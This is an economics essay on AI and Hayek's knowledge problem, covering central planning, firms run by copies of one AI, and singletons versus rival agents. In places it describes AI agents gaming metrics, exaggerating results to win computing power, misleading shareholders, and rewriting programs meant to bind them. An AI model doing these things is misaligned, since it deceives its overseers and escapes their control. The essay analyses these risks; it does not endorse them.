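The Cosmos Institute essay *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that driving is a special case. A bank manager may sense that something is wrong with a borrower from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her knowledge of the town. The essay contends that more processing power can't supply her framework for interpreting him. But a bank could test this by comparing how well she and a model given recordings of the same meetings predict which borrowers will default. If the model did as well, even in unfamiliar towns, the bank wouldn't need her tacit knowledge for that decision.

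To pass a similar test and refute Hayek's 1945 argument more generally, a central planner would have to decide as well and as promptly as the people on the spot, across most of the economy, without delegating to them.

### Facts that nobody knows yet

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He pointed out that it would be absurd to hold a race if everyone already knew who would win. He conceded that the economy could produce more if someone could gather all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire and enter it into a computer, but he knew of no way to do this.

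Some of these unknown facts already exist, such as a cheaper way to make steel, and one persistent researcher might find them. Others may not exist until people choose. The economist Lynne Kiesling asks how much someone would pay for a can of sparkling water. The person may have no answer until she has walked five miles on a hot day and sees a can for $1.49.

Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 over his colleagues' objections. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. This is good evidence that surveys can miss demand that a product will create, but it doesn't show that only a market could have revealed that demand, since a planner could also have put a few thousand Walkmans on sale.

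Lange had noticed the same problem. He pointed out that building a television industry creates the demand for television sets, so present prices are a poor guide to long-term investment. He concluded that planners should make those investments, whereas Hayek's followers think rival entrepreneurs should. They disagree about who is more likely to try something despite unfavorable forecasts. Rivals have an advantage if their opinions differ, because a product will be tried as long as one of them believes in it.

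Hayek thought nobody could test the discovery argument directly. If we don't know which facts there are to discover, we can't say how many of them competition has missed. He thought we could only compare societies that use competition with those that don't. The record of planned economies supports him, although those economies also gave managers little reason to innovate.

Simulations have not supplied the missing evidence. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning by one centre with planning by several, but it uses fixed production recipes and doesn't yet give the systems the same discovery problem. In a better test, a planner would record its forecasts of which products would succeed before rival firms launched them, and would propose products of its own. The discovery argument would be seriously weakened if the planner regularly identified the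 successful products and its own products regularly beat them, including in unfamiliar markets.

### How AI could move control to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model how AI could change who should control a firm's assets. In one of their examples, a headquarters oversees two cafés, each with its own manager. A manager can work to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. She has more reason to make the effort if she owns her café, because she would keep some of the benefit even if she left the chain. Headquarters can coordinate the two cafés if it owns both.

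The comparison depends on two numbers:

- *λ* is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together instead of one café's.
- *α* is the share of that effort's value, as measured with headquarters and one café, that she could get on her own.

The parties divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they would add over all the orders in which they could join. Leaving out what is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore better whenever

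λ > 1 + 3α

If she could get 20% of the value alone, central ownership is guaranteed to be better when coordination makes her effort more than 60% more valuable. It may be better even when coordination adds less.

The result changes if managers can't pass on what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a café is worthless to anyone without its manager's local knowledge. Headquarters then gets nothing extra from owning the second café when it works with only the first manager. Central ownership weakens the managers' incentives without strengthening those of headquarters, so it is worse for any value of *λ*. The formula applies again if AI turns the local knowledge into data that headquarters can own.

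AI can also increase the amount of information that headquarters can handle. With *N* similar cafés, of which headquarters can process only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* must exceed about 6 if headquarters can process 20 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can process all 100.

The model probably overstates how sharp the change is, because a headquarters with imperfect knowledge of local tastes could still run a café. In the model, output is also a fixed function of effort and assets, so nobody can open a new kind of café and be surprised by how customers react. The model therefore addresses Hayek's 1945 argument but not his 1968 one.

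As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. They also note that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The cookie shops show that a computer can take over routine decisions, but retail concentration may have other causes, such as mergers. Even if the trend continued, larger firms could still compete with one another.

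Several forces push the other way:

- Some knowledge may resist codification, especially about rare situations and unusual tastes.
- Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself.
- Contracts between AI agents would still be incomplete, and the agents' own activity could multiply the situations that a contract has to cover.
- Laws may require human decisions, and people may prefer them.

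Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect exceptions like these to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. But they say local decision-making may do better during periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, which is a large exception when the question is where innovations come from.

### Can a planner discover as well as predict?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2023 article by the economist Daron Acemoglu as similar in spirit to their work. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, reads all three as suggesting that AI may reduce the advantage of people on the spot and revive some kinds of planning. Zou accepts that AI strengthens the case for planning in areas such as logistics, but argues that Hayek's main point still holds. He writes that prediction is not discovery, and that a simulated price is not one that people have reached by risking their own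 property.

Zou is right that predicting demand for existing products doesn't show that a planner could invent new ones. His point about simulated prices is less decisive. A simulation that correctly predicted what people would offer would give the same price as the market, so the difference between simulated and real offers matters only where the predictions are wrong. That is most likely with new products, but a planner can run trials of those too.

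Human entrepreneurs also learn from the past, and an AI system can collect new evidence, as the aptamer-designing agents did. Other economists therefore go too far when they argue that AI can't act as an entrepreneur because its training data come entirely from the past. To show that an economy needs competition as well as experiments, Hayek's followers have to argue that independent owners would try things that a single planner never would.

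### If a planner could read what people want

Hayek was writing about human planners. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which restates the Austrian economists' ideas as axioms and theorems, covers planners with human-like limits and excludes one that knows everything. An advanced AI system might fall between these two kinds of planner.

If such a system could accurately simulate each customer, including how she would feel after a week with a new product, it could have found the demand for the Walkman before anyone built one. Her preference would still have formed through experience, but that experience would have been simulated and would not have required a shop or a rival firm.

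The system would have more trouble where people's wants depend on one another's choices. If everyone wants the messaging app that their friends use, a small error about a few early users could lead the system to predict the wrong winner. But a planner that can choose the app for everyone only has to know which one would serve people best, and that may be much easier than predicting which one would have won.

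Even a planner who knew exactly what everyone wanted would have to decide how to weigh those wants. If half the passengers want a quieter aircraft and half want a cheaper one, and there are resources to develop only one, the planner has to put one group first. Hayek thought an advantage of markets was that people can pursue different aims without agreeing on how to rank them. But markets give more weight to the wants of people with more money.

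An agent that served only its own fixed goals would have no customers to satisfy, but it would still need to find out which alloys resist heat and which proteins bind to a target. Hayek distinguished scientific discoveries, which concern lasting regularities, from the temporary and local facts that competition reveals. The agent's remaining questions would be mostly scientific, and it could in principle answer them alone if it thought of the right tests.

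### Planning for agents with the same AI

Firms' computers may improve along with the planner's. Suppose the planner has 100 times as much computing power as any one of 1,000 firms. If it tries to simulate them all, it has only a tenth as much computing power for each firm as that firm has for its own decisions. The firms may also change their plans if they expect the planner to act on its forecast.

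Cosmos Institute concludes that a planner has no fixed economy to measure, because people's expectations shift when someone observes them and intervenes. This goes too far, since a large retailer can predict next week's milk sales without much trouble. The argument is more convincing for investment and new products, where firms gain by surprising one another.

The planner's task would be easier if all the firms used copies of the same AI model. The planner could run a copy to predict how the firms would judge any information it shared with them. Such similar firms would also add less variety to the search for new products, so the planner would lose less by taking over their decisions.

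The planner could avoid much of the prediction by giving the firms orders, but it would still depend on their reports. Zou warns that people may hide the truth or learn to score well on whatever the planner measures. A factory's AI could write the forecast most likely to win it more steel, while the planner's AI looked for signs of exaggeration. Even if every report were honest, the planner would miss the results of any experiments that the firms would have chosen to run but it would not.

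## Can one agent run a market inside itself?

If a planner would overlook experiments that its firms would have chosen, it could let the firms choose. It would own every firm but leave each one alone, intervening only where that brought a net gain. The American economist Oliver Williamson called this selective intervention and used it to pose a puzzle about the size of firms.

Suppose ten small firms each earn $10 million a year. A buyer merges them and tells the managers to carry on as before, so they still earn $100 million. The buyer then makes one change that clearly pays, such as sharing a warehouse, and earnings rise to $103 million. If this always works, a merged firm never does worse than its parts and sometimes does better. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, pointed out that if we repeat this argument, we should end up with a single firm that runs everything.

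A small supplier could keep selling to the same customers after a merger, as Williamson (2009) notes in *The limits of firms*. The larger scale that comes from selling to many customers therefore can't explain why small suppliers do well, so the explanation must lie in how people behave after a merger.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

In Williamson's account, which he first set out in a 1985 book, the plan depends on four promises:

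1. The head office lets each unit keep what it earns, after costs such as depreciation, so that its managers have as much reason to work hard as before.
2. The managers take good care of equipment that now belongs to the head office.
3. The head office intervenes only when it expects a net gain.
4. It reports those gains honestly and shares them as agreed.

Both sides have reasons to break these promises. A manager who plans to leave in three years can skip maintenance, and the damage will be hard to trace to her. The head office controls the accounts, so if it owes a manager a tenth of her unit's $12 million profit, it can charge the unit an extra $5 million for overheads and save $500,000. Separate firms can go to court over a broken contract, but courts mostly leave disputes inside a firm to its bosses. Managers who foresee this make less effort and spend more time lobbying. The firm then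 has to rely on salaries and supervision, which give weaker incentives than keeping one's own profits.

In *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, Foss (2006) objects that promises between separate firms also fail. He suggests that where courts are unreliable, promises may be kept better within a firm than between firms, so more mergers would make sense. Williamson's argument is therefore strongest in countries where a small firm can rely on the courts.

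In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether large firms are unable to leave their divisions alone or just unwilling to. He imagines a dozen companies merging into one, with each becoming a division that has its own accounts, bonuses and "tracking stock", a share whose price follows that division. He suspects this would be possible but few chief executives would choose it, because a boss who leaves the divisions alone has little to do and perhaps should earn less than the people running them. If Hanson is right, a boss with no interest in status or pay could run a large firm much better.

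The evidence on firm size is less clear than the theory. According to Tellusant's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a study of the 784 largest American manufacturers found that the drawbacks of size slowed growth and reduced profits. But Canbäck (2002), who did the study, argues that the advantages of size tend to offset these drawbacks, so a firm's size predicts its performance poorly.

### Good intentions and ownership

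Even a well-meaning owner can find it hard to imitate a market. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, compares several formal explanations of this difficulty and finds that in all of them the owner keeps making decisions after agreeing the contract, and that these differ from the decisions an outside customer would make.

Crémer's own 1995 model is an example. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose half of all workshop managers are skilled. A skilled manager succeeds 90% of the time if she works hard and 50% if she doesn't, while an unskilled one always fails. Hard work costs her the equivalent of $10,000, and keeping her position for another year is worth $40,000.

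An outside customer sees only results, so it drops any supplier who fails. Working hard raises a skilled manager's chance of keeping the contract by 40 percentage points, which is worth $16,000 to her, so she works hard. An owner who can examine the workshop from inside knows that she is skilled. The owner will keep her even if she fails, because a replacement has only a 50% chance of being skilled, so she gains nothing by working hard.

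The owner would do better if it could promise to ignore what it knows, but after a failure it would be foolish to keep that promise. This result depends on the owner seeing the worker's skill but not her effort, because if it could see both, it could pay her directly for working hard.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's 1986 property-rights theory attributes the difference to who owns the equipment. Suppose a workshop manager can spend $30,000 developing a better part for a car maker. If they work together, the part will add $100,000 to their joint profits. They can't write a contract for a part that nobody has designed yet, so they bargain after it is developed and split the gain from reaching agreement equally.

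| Owner of the workshop | Manager's income without agreement | Car maker's income without agreement | Manager's income with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | $40,000, from another customer | $0 | $70,000 |
| Car maker | $0 | $60,000, from using the part without her | $20,000 |

The manager will develop the part only if she owns the workshop. If the car maker's own spending mattered more, the car maker might be the better owner. In this theory, merging can therefore help or harm innovation, depending on whose effort matters more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig used the same reasoning in their café example.

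Crémer reports an objection by the economist Michael Riordan, who thought a merger mattered because it gave the owner control of the accounts, regardless of who owned the equipment. An owner who controls the accounts can't convincingly promise a very large reward, because the owner could understate the results to avoid paying it. Both theories assume that the two sides want different things.

### Oticon and Google

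Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, came close to running a market inside one firm. Its share of the world market had fallen from 15% in 1979 to 7% by the end of 1987. In August 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, abolished the departments at headquarters and let anyone propose a project. Employees chose which projects to join, and project leaders competed for staff and negotiated their pay. Kolind and three other managers formed a committee that approved projects and reviewed them every three months.

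In *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, Foss (2001) reports that the company halved its development time and raised its profit margin from 1.8% in 1991 to 17.9% in 1994. Staff also revived work on in-the-ear hearing aids that the company had begun in 1979 and shelved. The new organization probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the product that insiders say saved the company came out in 1991, and engineers must have done much of the work on it before the change.

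The committee could stop any project or move its staff at any time, and it often did. Employees lost motivation, and in 1995 they complained at a meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!" From 1996 the company brought back layers of management. Managers now examined ideas more carefully before approving them and adopted a policy of letting approved projects finish.

Foss mainly blames the committee's interventions, but he also notes that about 70 projects ran at once, nobody tracked how employees divided their time, and leaders could poach one another's staff. Some teams kept knowledge from competing teams. He relied mostly on published accounts and a few interviews, so it is hard to be sure which of these problems did the most damage. Profit margins stayed above 12% after the retreat, but by 2001 the company had produced nothing as radical as its first digital hearing aid, released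 in 1996.

Frequent intervention doesn't always do harm. Notes from Strategy Scholar's *More on Selective Intervention* describes a later study by Foss and others of 528 units within a European financial firm. Units carried out strategy better where staff saw headquarters intervening often, perhaps because staff knew what headquarters expected. But carrying out a strategy from headquarters is very different from finding something headquarters hadn't thought of.

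Google tried to shelter ventures from its own bureaucracy. *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (Klein, 2010) cites a news report that some "autonomous units" could operate like start-ups, with almost no approvals from headquarters. Google provided legal help, offices and travel. Insiders doubted that the arrangement would last. Google later set up Area 120, an incubator where employees could work full time on their own ideas. It cancelled about half of the incubator's projects in 2022 and closed most of the rest in 2023. Google may have been right to close them, since most start-ups fail too. But independent start-ups would not all have lost their funding because one company changed its priorities.

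### The soft budget constraint

A funder can also keep projects going for too long. János Kornai noticed that managers of socialist firms expected the state to cover their losses and so had little reason to avoid them. He called this a soft budget constraint. In 1995, Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed how it can arise even when a funder cares only about returns.

Suppose each project costs $10 million to start. A quick project returns $15 million after a year. A slow one returns nothing by then, but will return $14 million if the funder puts in another $10 million. Only the managers know which kind they have. A slow project loses $6 million overall, so the funder should promise to close any project that has returned nothing after a year. But by then it has already spent the first $10 million and will gain $4 million by continuing, so it breaks the promise.

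Managers who enjoy running a project regardless of what it returns will expect this and propose slow ones. With six quick projects and four slow ones, the funder gains $30 million on the quick ones and loses $24 million on the slow ones, which leaves $6 million. If the managers believed the promise, they would propose only the quick projects and the funder would keep all $30 million.

Dewatripont and Maskin argued that small, separate lenders can keep the promise to stop funding slow projects because they run out of money. A slow project then needs a second lender, and the first has less reason to supervise it carefully because someone else will collect part of the return. If poor supervision cuts the return from $14 million to $9 million, nobody will put in another $10 million.

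A market of small lenders would also refuse some worthwhile long projects that a single rich funder can support. Suppose another slow project costs $20 million in total and would return $22 million under one funder. If splitting the funding again cuts the return by $5 million, the project will return only $17 million and nobody will start it.

In 1998, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu argued that an organization that finds it hard to close projects will screen them more strictly at the start, and so reject some promising but uncertain ideas. Oticon's managers were in a similar position after 1996. Once they had promised to let projects finish, they had to approve them more carefully.

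### A firm made of copies

Suppose one AI system runs a whole firm through copies of itself, and every copy has the same goal. Many of the problems in a human firm then disappear:

| Problem in a human firm | In a firm of copies with one goal |
|---|---|
| Managers save effort or neglect equipment | Disappears |
| Managers lobby or hide knowledge to protect their careers | Disappears |
| The head office falsifies accounts to avoid paying rewards | Disappears |
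| Managers propose projects they know will lose money | Disappears |
| The head office breaks its promise to leave a unit alone | Verifiable commitments might solve it |
| The head office stops a line of work because it looks bad | Remains, though fixed rules can help |
| One head office judges every project | Remains |
| All units depend on one budget | Remains |
| Units make the same mistakes | Remains |

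Most of Williamson's answer depends on problems that would disappear among copies of one agent. Crémer's skilled manager would work hard without any threat of losing her position. McAfee and McMillan (1995) argued in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* that private information makes a hierarchy more costly the further the information has to travel to reach the decision-maker. Copies would have no reason to exploit what only they knew, so information would move more freely, though sending and reading reports would still take time.

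The soft budget constraint would also largely disappear. No copy would propose a project it knew to be a bad investment. If a project turned out to be slow anyway, it would be sensible to spend $10 million more to get $14 million back.

All of this depends on the copies sharing the same goal. Suppose the head office imitates a market by giving more computing power to units with good results, and then trains its copies on those results. The copies may come to exaggerate their results, as human managers do. Internal competition could therefore recreate the conflicts of interest that a single goal had removed.

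Since copies don't lose motivation, a promise to leave them alone would mainly protect the firm from the head office's own mistakes. Suppose a good line of research takes five years, and each year its results have a 20% chance of looking bad through luck alone. If the head office stops any line after one bad year, only 33% of good lines will finish. If it waits for two bad years in a row, 87% will finish, but it will spend longer on bad lines. An agent that knew these figures could choose a sensible rule without needing a promise. With unfamiliar ideas, it would have to guess how often a good line looks bad.

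An agent that didn't trust its own guesses could bind itself more firmly than a human boss can. Foss suggests that managers can stay ignorant of a project's details, announce a policy of not intervening, or take a financial stake so that harmful meddling costs them money. An AI system could write a program that released computing power to a unit for five years, whatever the head office thought of the unit's results. The unit could read the code to verify the promise. But an agent able to rewrite itself might also be able to rewrite that program, unless somebody outside the agent controlled the program.

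A binding promise also prevents useful interventions. If one unit discovered a much better use for another's computing power, the head office could ask for that power back but not take it. The other unit would probably agree because it had the same goal.

Freedom alone might not produce much variety. A copy that has the same evidence as the head office will usually reach the same verdict and stop its line of work on its own. To prevent this, the agent would have to withhold some evidence from the copy, order it to continue, or give it different habits of judgement. Today's models make correlated errors, which suggests that different habits would be the hardest of these to arrange.

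The agent could go further and give a unit its own budget and a permanent right to refuse orders. Foss argues that a boss only lends employees the authority to make decisions, and that giving it away permanently means transferring ownership, which creates a new firm. By that reasoning, an agent that gave its units complete independence would split into several agents and no longer be running a market inside itself.

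If a single agent kept one budget, every line of work would depend on that agent's finances and opinions. An agent that lost half its computing power would probably cut the lines it thought least promising. Ten separate owners with the same total loss would also have to make cuts, but they might disagree about which lines to keep. A single agent could set aside a reserve for some unpopular lines, but it would still have to choose which ones to protect.

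### Will AI make firms larger or smaller?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will probably make firms much larger. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems as capable as people. It could copy its best engineer, or a whole successful team, and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. A central AI, which he calls "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive, could learn from everything its copies had seen. The company might spend $100 billion a year on computing power for mega-Sundar alone.

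Patel bases his prediction about size on economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because organizing work internally can be cheaper than buying it on the market. If copies of one AI understand each other perfectly, internal organization becomes very cheap. The company could also reproduce itself, which human companies can't do because they are made of people. Patel calls the essay speculative and says he is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

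But AI could also reduce the cost of buying from outsiders. *When corporations became too big*, a post on Mick Delaney's blog, argues that firms outsource more and sell off divisions when communication gets cheaper, contracts become more standardized and monitoring improves. Suppose a company spends $12 managing in-house production of a part and would spend $15 finding and supervising an outside supplier. If AI cuts the internal cost to $6 and the outside cost to $3, the company should start buying the part. Coase's theory supports either prediction, depending on which cost falls further.

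Cheap engineering could also let a large company with millions of AI engineers watch every start-up and quickly copy any product that sold well. The company would grow without finding new ideas itself, but fewer people might start companies if they expected to be copied.

Patel expects his automated firm to innovate more because its millions of minds would share everything they learned. He borrows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that larger, better-connected populations produce more ideas. However, a million copies of one AI would not give a firm the variety of a million people. Sharing every lesson at once could also remove the differences that helped Brackbill and Centola's sparsely connected groups. Patel praises the firm's single coherent vision, which would help it build a complicated product but could make it slow to notice that the vision was wrong.

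Patel himself doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy. He cites the essayist Gwern Branwen's argument that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which companies get from profit and loss. Without that check, a very large firm could get better and better at meeting targets that have little to do with what customers want. Patel therefore expects markets to keep selecting among automated firms. He leaves open whether each firm would plan centrally or give its more successful departments extra money and computing power.

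Shareholders would be another check, but Patel thinks their job would be harder. The AI managers would know everything about the company, while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. Copies that share a goal wouldn't cheat one another, but they might still mislead the shareholders if the shareholders wanted something different.

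## What would a civilization lose or gain by replacing rivals with one self-redesigning agent?

Patel's automated firms would still have competitors, unlike the "singleton" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) considered in *What is a Singleton?* A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

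A singleton could contain many independent agents with different aims, as a liberal democracy does, instead of planning everything itself. A machine singleton might also use evolutionary algorithms to make itself more diverse inside. But none of the agents inside it could stop it if it chose to overrule them.

### Bostrom's case for limiting competition

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races and a race to colonize space in which everyone wastes resources to get there first. He took the space example from a model by the economist Robin Hanson.

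In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that competition could also eliminate things people value. The argument has four steps:

1. Music, humour and play cost time and resources.
2. They survived in the past partly because they helped people attract mates and allies, for example by displaying talent.
3. Future minds that can copy themselves may find cheaper ways to prove their abilities, such as a certificate from an inspector.
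4. Minds that give up these activities will then multiply faster and end up with nearly all the resources.

Even consciousness might disappear if unconscious programs could do the same work with fewer resources. A group that kept its conscious minds would lose ground to groups that replaced them, so Bostrom thought only a singleton could reliably prevent the loss of consciousness.

Suppose two groups of minds start with equal resources. One spends part of its income on music and grows by 10% a year, while the other grows by 12%. After 100 years, the musicians' share of the total has fallen from 50% to 14%, but they are almost 14,000 times richer than at the start. They can keep playing unless the other group takes their resources or both groups run short of something they need. The third step is also a guess, since nobody knows what such minds would find useful.

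The result also depends on who selects. People, for example, have bred most dogs to be gentle. *The Selfish Machine* argues that when people with foresight choose which AI systems survive, even a ruthless market may not favour selfish ones. But it accepts that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

### Hanson's case for keeping it

Robin Hanson fears that a world without enough competition will decline. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on coercion and feedback* (2019) quotes him as caring most about good processes for feedback, learning and innovation, and he thinks governments tend to weaken these processes.

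In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies this to whole cultures. A culture's norms drift and its conditions change, so cultures stay adapted only if there is enough variety among them, and strong enough selection, to keep up. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine or disease often destroyed those that drifted into harmful habits, and their neighbours took over. Now a single elite culture dominates the world, and cultures rarely die. Hanson warns that "maladaptive lineages go away", whatever else they achieve.

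He worries about norms that individuals can't easily change alone, such as those affecting how many children people have. He isn't worried about technology and business methods, which he thinks are improving at record rates because people can easily vary them. He admits that splitting the world into isolated groups would greatly harm innovation. His argument therefore supports rivals more as protection against a slow decline than as a source of inventions.

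Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives reasons to doubt that selection among cultures was ever very effective. Large cultures can last for millennia, while their practices change much faster, so selection has little chance to sort good practices from bad. Branwen thinks companies also barely evolve, because they can't copy themselves, as Patel also observed. AI agents could copy themselves, so selection among them might be much stronger than selection among firms or cultures, for better or worse.

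Hanson and Bostrom also disagree about what would count as a loss. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson treats AI systems as descendants that can inherit human culture. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he responds to a book predicting that AI would develop alien desires and kill everyone by arguing that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants whose values changed. Someone who accepts this argument will be less troubled if future minds give up music for something else. But surviving competition doesn't make a way of life good, so Hanson's argument about lineages that disappear can't settle what counts as a loss.

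### Would one agent decay?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson observes that biospheres and industries with many diverse firms tend to keep innovating, whereas organisms, empires and large software systems tend to decay. Older firms also grow more slowly than young ones. In *Our Eight Great Contests*, he adds that competition improved organizations as a whole even though the culture inside each one decayed. He leaves open whether a world government would decay in the same way.

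Large programs decay because each change makes their parts depend more on one another, which makes the next change harder. Reorganizing the code helps for a while, but owners nearly always end up rewriting the program from scratch. An agent that can redesign itself could also rewrite itself from scratch, so this kind of decay need not be fatal. But a program's owner judges it from outside, while the agent would have to judge for itself whether it is failing and whether the replacement is better.

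### Judging a change to oneself

An agent that redesigns itself predicts the effect of each change and adopts the change if the result looks better by its current standard. Its methods can improve enormously while the standard stays wrong. Suppose an agent wants to prevent deaths from heart disease and judges drugs by how much they lower a substance in the blood. It rewrites itself until it finds such drugs a thousand times faster. If lowering the substance doesn't help patients, the drugs won't prevent deaths, however quickly the agent finds them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote their own code, but they were still judged by their scores on a fixed benchmark.

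The agent can correct this mistake on its own by following patients until it sees how many die. But its own beliefs determine whether it does. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the standard is wrong. A check would cost $10 million, and using a wrong standard would cost $500 million. The agent then values the check at only $5 million, so it doesn't run one. If such standards are actually wrong one time in ten, the check is worth $50 million.

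The agent can discover some mistakes without any check or rival. If it builds a wing that breaks, it will find out. But if its standard leads it to ignore a drug it could have invented, nothing happens to reveal the mistake. A rival with another standard might invent the drug, and then the agent could see what it had missed. Bostrom lists similar protections for countries. If one stagnates, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and better-run societies may inspire reform. He says a bad singleton would remove these protections and leave everything dependent on it.

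The agent can learn from a rival's success only if it can see that success and has reason to believe it. Suppose a rival announces that a drug the agent rejected saves lives. The rival would announce this 90% of the time if the agent's standard were wrong. If it would also do so 50% of the time when the standard was right, perhaps to attract investors, the agent's estimate of the chance that its standard is wrong should rise only from 1% to 1.8%, and the check still isn't worth its cost. If outside inspectors cut the rate of false announcements from 50% to 1%, the estimate should rise to about 48%, and the check would be worth about $240 million.

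Competition can also remove a mistaken agent even if the agent learns nothing, as it does with failing firms. Branwen describes bankruptcy as a slow outer test of the managers' faster planning inside the firm. The test is very wasteful, because a company makes millions or billions of decisions and bankruptcy doesn't show which were bad.

An agent's final goals are harder to correct than its working standards, because it will judge any new final goal by the old one and usually refuse it. A rival can stop the agent from devoting everything to the old goal, even if it can't prove that goal wrong. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a world government run by futarchy, his own proposal for voting on goals and using betting markets to choose policies. If its goals were to preserve itself and please its residents, it might suppress rivals while the population shrank towards extinction,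 and greater competence would make the mistake harder to escape.

### When rivals don't help

Rivals can't expose a mistaken standard if they have all copied it. Like copies of one AI model, they may all wrongly reject the same drug, and each will be reassured that the others agree.

The contest may also fail to reward useful research. Suppose the slower-growing group in the earlier example spends its money on long-term research instead of music. Its share will still fall to 14% unless its discoveries make it grow faster. If everyone can copy the discoveries at once, its rivals will grow faster too, and it will still fall behind. This weakens the case for keeping rivals, because the agent can learn most from public results, which are also the easiest to copy. Patents and prizes can help by rewarding discoveries that others can see.

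### The costs of rivalry

Rivals who keep their results secret repeat one another's work. Suppose one of 100 equally promising approaches to a problem works, and ten rivals each have time to try ten. If each rival chooses at random, together they will try about 65 different approaches, whereas one agent with the same resources could try all 100. But if that agent mistakenly ruled out 40 approaches, it would have a 60% chance of finding the one that works, compared with about 65% for the rivals.

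Rivalry also encourages haste, which is more dangerous. Suppose two laboratories are racing for a prize worth $100 million. They have equal chances of winning if both run full safety tests or both skip them. If only one skips them, it has an 80% chance of winning. Each laboratory that skips the tests has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs both laboratories $100 million.

| | Expected gain |
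|---|---|
| Both test | $50 million each |
| One skips the tests | $70 million for that laboratory, $10 million for the other |
| Both skip the tests | $30 million each |

Each laboratory does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and end up with $30 million each instead of $50 million. A single owner would run the tests, but so would two rivals under an enforced testing rule.

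Whether having several independent agents makes a civilization safer depends on how far one agent's mistake spreads. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of getting stuck with a bad standard. A single agent would leave the civilization stuck 20% of the time, but five would all get stuck only 0.03% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Now suppose each agent also has a 2% chance of releasing something that kills everyone. Having five agents instead of one raises the chance of that disaster from 2% to almost 10%, because any of them could cause it.

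AI companies face a version of this choice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what should happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of mental work, might become a world government. It tentatively prefers a government-led project, because a company's AI would by default serve the chief executive or whoever governs the company. Another Forethought paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, tentatively argues against merging the Western projects, warning that a merger would concentrate power and might intensify the race with China.

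In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race without ending it. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. These proposals and Forethought's are mainly about power and safety, so they don't settle which arrangement would discover more.

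### Arrangements in between

A civilization could keep some benefits of rivalry without accepting all its costs.

| Arrangement | What stays independent | What a central body decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes | Methods and the money people risk | The goal and the test for success | Competitors earn nothing for finding a better goal |
| Federation with protected research budgets | Each member's choice of projects | How much everyone pays | Members may all choose the same fashionable projects |
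| Rival teams under common safety rules | Methods, owners and most goals | Which risks nobody may take | One bad rule blocks every team |
| Separate lineages of agents | Training, habits of judgement and working standards | Which differences to allow at the start | Lineages may become alike or come into conflict |

Prizes work best when the sponsor can recognize success without knowing how to achieve it. In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude. John Harrison, a clockmaker without formal scientific training, eventually built a watch accurate enough to do it. But even with a clear goal, it matters who judges the entries. The judges included astronomers, many of whom expected the answer to come from observing the Moon, and they made Harrison wait years for most of his reward.

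A federation can pay for discoveries that no member would fund alone. If a discovery costs $30 million and is worth $5 million to each of ten members, none will pay for it alone, but a tax of $3 million each leaves every member $2 million better off. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* argues that shared goods like this are most likely to get funding when power is widely spread but a government can tax people for goods they vote for. If a majority could also decide which experiments to run, unpopular ideas would lose their funding first. Members' research budgets therefore need protection through several bad years, and each member needs to be free to choose its own projects.

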